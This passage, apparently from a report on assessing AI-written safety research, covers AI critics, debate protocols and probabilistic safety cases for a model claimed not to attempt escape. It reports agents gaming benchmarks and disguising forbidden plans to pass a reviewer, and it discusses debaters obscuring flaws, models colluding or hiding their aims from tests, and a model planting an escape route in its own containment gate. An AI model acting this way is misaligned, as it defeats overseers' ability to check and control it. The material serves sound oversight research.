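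This success does not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because the benchmarks made the task nearly crisp. People had already done the fuzzy part, which was deciding which benchmarks to use. That choice mattered, because when the agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning each one. Chen and colleagues made the agents write a short paper about each method before seeing any results, so that they could not change the explanation afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. The reviewer could ask for the same precautions in the invented case.

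A later check of the full records found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases.

| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Built training data that imitated the benchmark | 10 |
| Disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the proposal reviewer | 8 |

Some cases belong in more than one row. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from cheating. But the monitor that confirmed the cases ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the model does not classify as cheating. The eight disguised plans are also direct examples of research writing that an AI system shaped to get past a reviewer.

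In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agents were trying to raise the score on that same audit, and Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. The approach also requires a benchmark, so researchers cannot use it on failures that don't have one yet.

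### AI critics

An AI critic reads the work and lists possible flaws, and a human reviewer then checks each one. This uses the reviewer's time well if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system in which some AI agents write proofs and others review them. The system found a flaw in the proof behind a published privacy algorithm and gave a counterexample with three items, which an expert can check far faster than the original proof.

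Researchers measure how much critics miss by planting errors in real papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The best found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. The table shows the highest detection rate any reviewer achieved for each type of error.

| Type of error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
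|---|---|---|
| Misreported sources | 47% | 60% |
| Wrong or inconsistent numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| Other inconsistencies | 82% | 84% |

Instructions made a large difference. When Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, received a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, it found 29% of the errors and wrote no programs to check the papers. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 programs and found 61%. It never opened the sources the papers cited, although it could have. A reviewer who receives an AI review should ask for the log, because the review alone may not show which checks the system made.

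For most systems, under 10% of comments on papers without planted errors were false alarms. Comments about mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. AI judges made most of these judgments, and people checked the detection results for only one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues also built the system that did best of the 12 on astrophysics.

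Other tests give similar detection rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors in papers from eight fields, and that six models together found 83.3%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

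In all seven of the errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without that statement, a reader could not rule out that they might have hidden the ones that did not work. A safety paper could have the same kind of gap if its author never considered one route of escape.

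Using several systems helps less than one would expect from their separate scores. Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking missed 7 in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have missed about 1 in 6,500. They also made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, which would take a person three working weeks to go through at two minutes each.

Suppose the ten papers in the invented submission contain five important errors, and the pooled AI critics find 93% of them. On average, 0.35 errors would remain, so the chance of at least one remaining would be about 30%. If one in ten such errors is fatal to the developer's claim, the chance that a fatal error remains is about 3.4%, which is 34 times the reviewer's target. The true risk could be higher, because the planted errors were mostly ones that someone can point to on the page. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left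 out questions such as whether the experiments were adequate, which are closer to the hard-to-supervise tasks.

### Debate

A reviewer with a single AI adviser hears only one side. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with this adviser than with two debaters, and many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

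Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code and a second, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which depends on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs.

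If every claim in an argument divides into ten smaller ones, a critic can get from the conclusion to any one of 1,000 statements in three rounds. The judge then checks only that statement, so the method catches an error only if the critic can find the statement that contains it.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

A dishonest debater can protect a false claim by dividing the argument for it into many difficult parts. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to challenge a particular part, and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Carlos Simpson was in a similar position when he could show that a published theorem was false but not where its proof went wrong.

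Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate, so a debater does not need a special plan to produce them. One solution is to make the author write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge, but this gives up most of the saving in work. Their own solution changes what the critic has to do. One AI system, the prover, defends the claim, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

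1. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example with 1,000 parts, it can give each part a 99.9% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs every part and the errors are independent, the conclusion's probability is only about 37%. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is clearly wrong, which it cannot do because it does not know where the flaw is either.

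Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion. Many overlapping tests of a program can form a stable argument, because no single test is essential.

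The developer's 1,000-step argument would probably fail this condition even if every step were right, because a single wrong step would invalidate it. The reviewer would have to reject it and ask for an argument with more than one route to the conclusion. The method therefore makes false rejections more likely to avoid false acceptances.

The proof also assumes that people answer the final, simple questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they will in alignment research, where the final question may be how much people can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Experts may still disagree about the answer, but dividing the problem helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, is an author of both papers.

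An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. Reviewers should not expect research about oversight to contain fewer mistakes than other research.

### Debate with a weaker judge

Experiments are needed to establish how well debate works with real judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the abilities of AI judges and debaters and measured how often the judges picked the right side. They rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for each one lost. On a set of questions that often attract false answers, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

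Engels and colleagues used these results to calculate what would happen if a trusted model judged a slightly stronger one, which then judged a stronger one still. For a total gap of 400 points, even the best choice of steps succeeded only 51.7% of the time, and the rate fell for larger gaps. These rates come from fitted curves and assume that the two debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

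Newer experiments have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries they did not already know about. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Weaker AI judges sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, and in most settings they had no comparable gain.

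A more cooperative procedure may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that the judge can check. This raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. But if both advisers make the same error, they have no dispute to reduce.

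Judges were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, far above the reviewer's target error rate of 1 in 1,000. The comparison is harsh, because these experiments used short debates and judges without expertise. They show that debate can help, but one side winning a debate would not be enough reason for a reviewer to approve a dangerous model.

### Whether checking improves faster than the errors get worse

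Optimists expect AI-assisted review to keep up with AI-written research because the abilities that make a model a better author also make it a better critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better at criticising, and the dispute is about which effect is stronger.

Human review is also a low standard to beat. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The real number may be lower, because more than half of these were in mathematics, where AI reviewers raise many false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, and one expert confirmed that an AI reviewer had flagged a physiologically impossible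 number.

Jan Leike argues more generally in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a 2023 talk, that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, researchers could not convince each other of good ideas and would have to wait for everyone to think of them independently. Leike thinks this would be strange, which is one reason he is optimistic about AI-assisted review.

Leike's plan is to build trust in stages. People train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, then use it to help judge harder tasks, and train the next assistant on those. Leike acknowledges that people may not know when a task has become too hard for the current assistant to help them judge. The system doing the task may be able to detect this, and could then produce arbitrary output without anyone noticing.

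An experiment proposed by Leike could help settle the dispute. An AI system adds a subtle flaw to a copy of a real piece of AI work. Each evaluator sees either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random, and works with or without an AI assistant. Researchers then compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without the assistant. In an early version of this test, people who saw AI critiques found more flaws in short summaries.

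To find out whether the optimists or Bowkis and colleagues are right, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. They would also need to count the errors the models make when nobody plants any. The figures below are invented.

| Model generation | Serious errors per paper | Share that assisted reviewers miss | Missed errors per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
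| 1 | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 40 |

The papers improve in every generation, but by the third the reviewers are no better off than at the start. The quality of the papers alone would suggest that the optimists were right, and the missed share alone would suggest the opposite, so researchers would need both figures. They would also have to compare the last column with the same count for human-written papers.

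The planted flaws would have to resemble those that training produces, which are the ones reviewers tend to approve. Leike suggests that the system adding the flaws should be as capable as the assistant looking for them. But an assistant might then recognise its own style of flaw without understanding what was wrong. The experiment would also have to be fairly large, with about 290 planted flaws per group to distinguish reliably between reviewers who miss 20% of flaws and those who miss 30%.

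Tests on hard-to-supervise tasks are more difficult because somebody has to know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can answer, or using finished research too recent for the model to have seen in training. They also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. Such tests could show whether AI assistance still works on problems that experts can already solve. The reviewer would have to extrapolate from those results to research that no expert can judge.

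## Combining the evidence into one probability

The reviewer's target applies to the whole claim, but each estimate so far covers one part of the submission. Combining these estimates is mostly arithmetic. It is harder to account for the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which calculates that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

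P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The bar means "given". The first term is the report's own figure, multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of disaster, which is 10,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. Even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

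A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine, which estimates that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that.

Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but when the argument puts the risk close to zero, almost any other value is higher. At a conference in Oxford, a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that such a number is not robust, because it is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

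A safety argument can be flawed and still reach a true conclusion, so a flaw does not mean that disaster will follow. The safety report for an earlier collider is an example. Physicists had calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year that the collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter". Their analysis took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake. The analysis did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. By the time Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this, the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

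Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was about twice the highest they had predicted. A proof assistant can practically eliminate errors of calculation from the invented submission, but not errors of theory or model.

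### A conservative bound

The chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A cautious reviewer can avoid estimating it by assuming that disaster is certain if the argument is flawed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work out the consequences of this assumption in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

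Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that a system's probability of failure is below y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the failure probability at exactly y if the expert is right, and at 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure is then at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.010099, or about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000 with the same y, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident. Even if the argument were that the system can never fail, the expert would need to be 99.9% confident in it.

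Engineers met this problem at Sizewell B. Its primary protection software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Bishop and colleagues recall that some people seemed to reason that being reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 let them treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. By the formula, they would have needed 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure to justify using 1 in 1,000.

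The bound falls quickly once the system has run without failing. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000 starts with a bound of about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound drops to about 0.057%, because a system that was certain to fail would have failed on the first.

This bound is of limited help to the reviewer because it covers only one further demand, while the developer's claim covers a year of use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. The bound also never falls below the expert's original y, however long the system runs, unless the expert allows some chance that the system has no faults at all.

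### The probability of perfection

That chance is worth estimating separately. A system with no relevant faults will never fail, so a system's chance of surviving any number of uses is at least its probability of perfection. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives the example of a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If critical software fails on average once in 10 million flights, there is a 30% chance of at least one failure in that lifetime. If there is instead a 90% chance that the software is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 10%, even over a billion flights.

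This measure suits both the invented claim, which allows no attempts, and a proof, which covers every case. But a proof is only evidence of perfection. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines a perfect component as one that will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates, which requires more than meeting a written specification.

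Only some components can plausibly be perfect. Bertolino and Strigini suggest very simple, thoroughly checked programs, or programs that a formal proof shows to be free of one narrow kind of failure. The gate in the invented submission might qualify, but a frontier language model could not plausibly do so.

Ideally, the reviewer would estimate the probability of perfection from how often similar proofs had missed a fault, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected such figures. The reviewer also can't infer from a high probability of perfection how badly the system will behave if it is imperfect. The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have exposed it. So a component with a proof is still worth testing.

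Littlewood and Rushby combine the two kinds of evidence for a system with two safeguards, either of which can prevent an accident. Safeguard A is complex and fails with probability pA each time it is needed. Safeguard B is simple and has a probability pB of being imperfect. Assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance that both fail is then at most:

pA × pB

Multiplying is valid here because whether B is imperfect does not change from one occasion to the next. If pA and pB are known, learning that A has failed on a particular occasion does not make it more likely that B is imperfect. This reasoning does not work for two safeguards that both fail occasionally, because A's failure may be a sign that the occasion is hard for B too.

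In practice, people have to estimate pA and pB, and one misunderstanding could spoil both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that would defeat both safeguards:

chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They consider 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB plausible in a well-designed system, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, partly because some doubt of this kind always remains.

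### Ten papers with one assumption

Common causes matter just as much for research. Suppose each of the ten papers in the invented submission has a 20% chance of misleading the reviewer, and that any one sound paper is enough to support the argument. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead the reviewer is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million.

Suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, about 500,000 times higher than if their errors were independent. The reviewer could not discover this by judging the papers one at a time, because each could still have a 20% chance of misleading.

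If the argument requires every paper to be right, dependence instead makes it less likely to fail. When each of ten papers has a 20% chance of misleading, the chance that at least one misleads is 89% if they are independent, but only 20% if they always mislead together. The reviewer therefore has to know how the argument uses the papers before deciding whether a shared assumption strengthens or weakens it.

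Bowkis and colleagues expect dependence to be a serious problem when AI systems write the research. The systems may share parameters and training data, the people who review the papers may share biases, and the papers may share methods. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal state. But a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose two coins are tossed, and the first paper misleads if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin does, and the third if the coins match. Any two of these papers are independent, but all three mislead together a quarter of the time, instead of an eighth if they were fully independent.

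The links between pieces of evidence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, the argument in every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at the same time.

### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, describes the classic experiment on this problem. It tested the idea of taking a majority vote between separately written versions of a program. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version first had to pass 200 tests.

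The programs were reliable, with six never failing in a million further tests and the worst failing just under 1% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, including versions from different universities. One shared fault was in deciding whether three points lay on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 37 times, and each time another version failed too.

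People can make the same mistake without copying each other because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 10,000, but they actually both fail on one in 1,000.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that separate versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby note that the Airbus flight controls that use differently designed software versions have apparently had no critical failure. Separate versions can therefore make a system safer, but the versions'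 individual failure rates are not enough to calculate how much safer.

Making the teams work under slightly different conditions would probably not help much, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the faults that make programs fail together. The question has become practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce and that people are experimenting with them. Versions written by one model share its training, so a reviewer has even less reason to assume that they fail independently than that the students' programs do.

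### Stating confidence in a safety case

Standards give the reviewer little help with this. Bishop and colleagues observe that IEC 61508 limits failure rates but does not specify how confident anyone should be that a system meets those limits. A British study group discussed requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing rule about reducing risk, but the requirement had not been adopted when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

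One simple method doesn't require knowing how two estimates depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the reviewer can be at least 85% confident that both safeguards fail together less than once in 100 million demands. The conservative bound would turn the remaining 15% doubt into a 15% chance of failure.

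A Bayesian network represents the dependence directly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which statements affect which. Bowkis and colleagues cite Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2020, as a source of the proposal to map links between pieces of evidence this way.

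For the ten papers, the network would have one node for the shared assumption and an arrow from it to each paper. If the assumption is false, every paper misleads. If it is true, each misleads about 16% of the time, which keeps the overall chance that a paper misleads at 20%. If a repeat experiment then shows that one paper was misleading, the chance that the assumption is false rises from 5% to 25%, and the chance that any other paper misleads rises from 20% to about 37%. If a second paper also proves misleading, the chance that the assumption is false reaches 68%. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would discard those two and keep relying on the other eight.

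The network accounts only for links that someone has included. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods for supervising AI research, such as debate, also do not yet combine linked evidence properly. They suggest, among other things, reducing the amount of evidence by having an AI agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could then check the smaller set more carefully. There would be fewer links to model, though a false assumption could carry over into the new studies.

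### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured the 5% chance that the shared assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect strongly oppose assigning such probabilities to design faults, because they think it tempts people to delude themselves. A developer who needs a total below 1 in 1,000 can usually find inputs that produce it.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that the method is useful when it shows there is little ground for confidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. They have no alternative when they cannot avoid a choice, as with a model, where refusing to decide is also a choice.

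An invented figure of 1 in 1,000,000 should not persuade anyone that a model is safe. But reviewers can use rough numbers to show that a submission falls far short, or that one doubt matters much more than another, as long as the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the numbers. Littlewood and Rushby describe their figures as representations of what assessors believe, and reviewers should present their own the same way.

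### The verdict on the invented submission

The reviewer can now combine the evidence for the checkable version of the claim, which is that the model makes no attempt to escape for 12 months. The theorem about the gate is not part of this calculation, because even a blocked attempt would make the claim false.

Most of the inputs come from the separate checks. After two independent reviews, there is a 4.2% chance that a fatal slip remains in the 950 deductive steps. Each of the 50 judgements has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if one wrong judgement in ten is fatal, together they add a 4.9% chance of a fatal error. An individual paper has a 3.4% chance of containing a fatal error after the AI critics have reviewed it. For the checklist, a 0.06% risk remains after two independent checks of every item, and a possible false belief behind the whole list adds 0.1%.

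The reviewer also needs the chance that the claim is false if the argument for it fails. Suppose this chance would be 10% without the test episodes, with 5% for a model that would try to escape once in 1,000 episodes and 5% for one that would try once in 100,000. The 10,000 episodes without an escape attempt practically rule out the first model and hardly change the probability of the second, so the chance is now about 5%.

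Suppose the shared assumption is that models behave in real use as they do in tests. If this assumption is false, the clean episodes are poor evidence too, so the chance that the claim is false should be higher in that case, say 20%. Finally, suppose the argument allows a 1 in 10,000 risk even if everything in it is right.

| Source of risk | Chance of the flaw | Chance that the claim is then false | Contribution |
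|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in a deductive step | 4.2% | 5% | 0.21% |
| Wrong judgement | 4.9% | 5% | 0.24% |
| Error in an individual paper | 3.4% | 5% | 0.17% |
| False assumption shared by the papers and tests | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Release checklist | | | 0.16% |
| Risk that the argument itself allows | | | 0.01% |
| Total | | | 1.79% |

The total is about 1 in 56, or 18 times the target, so the reviewer should refuse the claim. Adding the rows overstates the risk, because two flaws could occur together, but the difference is negligible here.

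The shared assumption accounts for more than half of the total, and the 20% assigned to it is the least certain number in the table. The total would be about 1% if that number were 5%, and about 3.3% if it were 50%, so the verdict would not change. The ranking could change, because at 5% the assumption would matter no more than the judgements. A reviewer who used the conservative bound, and treated every flaw in the argument as making the claim false, would get a total of about 16.5%.

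These totals exclude the 1 in 100 chance that the model satisfies the claim as worded but is still dangerous. That chance does not count against the target for the claim, but anyone deciding whether to release the model should add it to the total.

### Which further check would help most

The next table shows what the total would be after several further checks, if each found nothing wrong.

| Further check | Total afterwards |
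|---|---|
| Third independent reviewer for the deductive steps | 1.65% |
| Machine check of all the deductive steps | 1.58% |
| Another 90,000 clean test episodes of the same kind | 1.42% |
| Experiment with an 80% chance of exposing a false shared assumption | 1.00% |
| The last three together | 0.54% |

Testing the assumption helps most. A team that doubts it could compare several earlier models' behavior in tests with complete logs of their behavior in use. The 80% is generous, because a model that hides its aims in tests might hide them in use too, and earlier models may differ from this one. Even so, the last three checks together would leave the total more than five times too high.

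The developer could get much closer by claiming less. Suppose the claim is only that no copy of the model's parameters will reach an outside machine. A copy gets out only if the model tries to send one and the gate has a route out, so the formula for two safeguards applies. The chance that the model tries is about 1.8%, and the chance that the real system has a route the theorem overlooked is 2%. Their product is 0.036%, or about 1 in 2,800.

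The probability of a common cause can then be at most 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,560. The most worrying common cause is that the model, or a closely related one, helped to write the gate or its specification. If that model was disposed to escape, it might have built in a way out, and the two safeguards would then fail together. Before accepting the narrower claim, the reviewer should have people write the specification and inspect the gate without that model's help.
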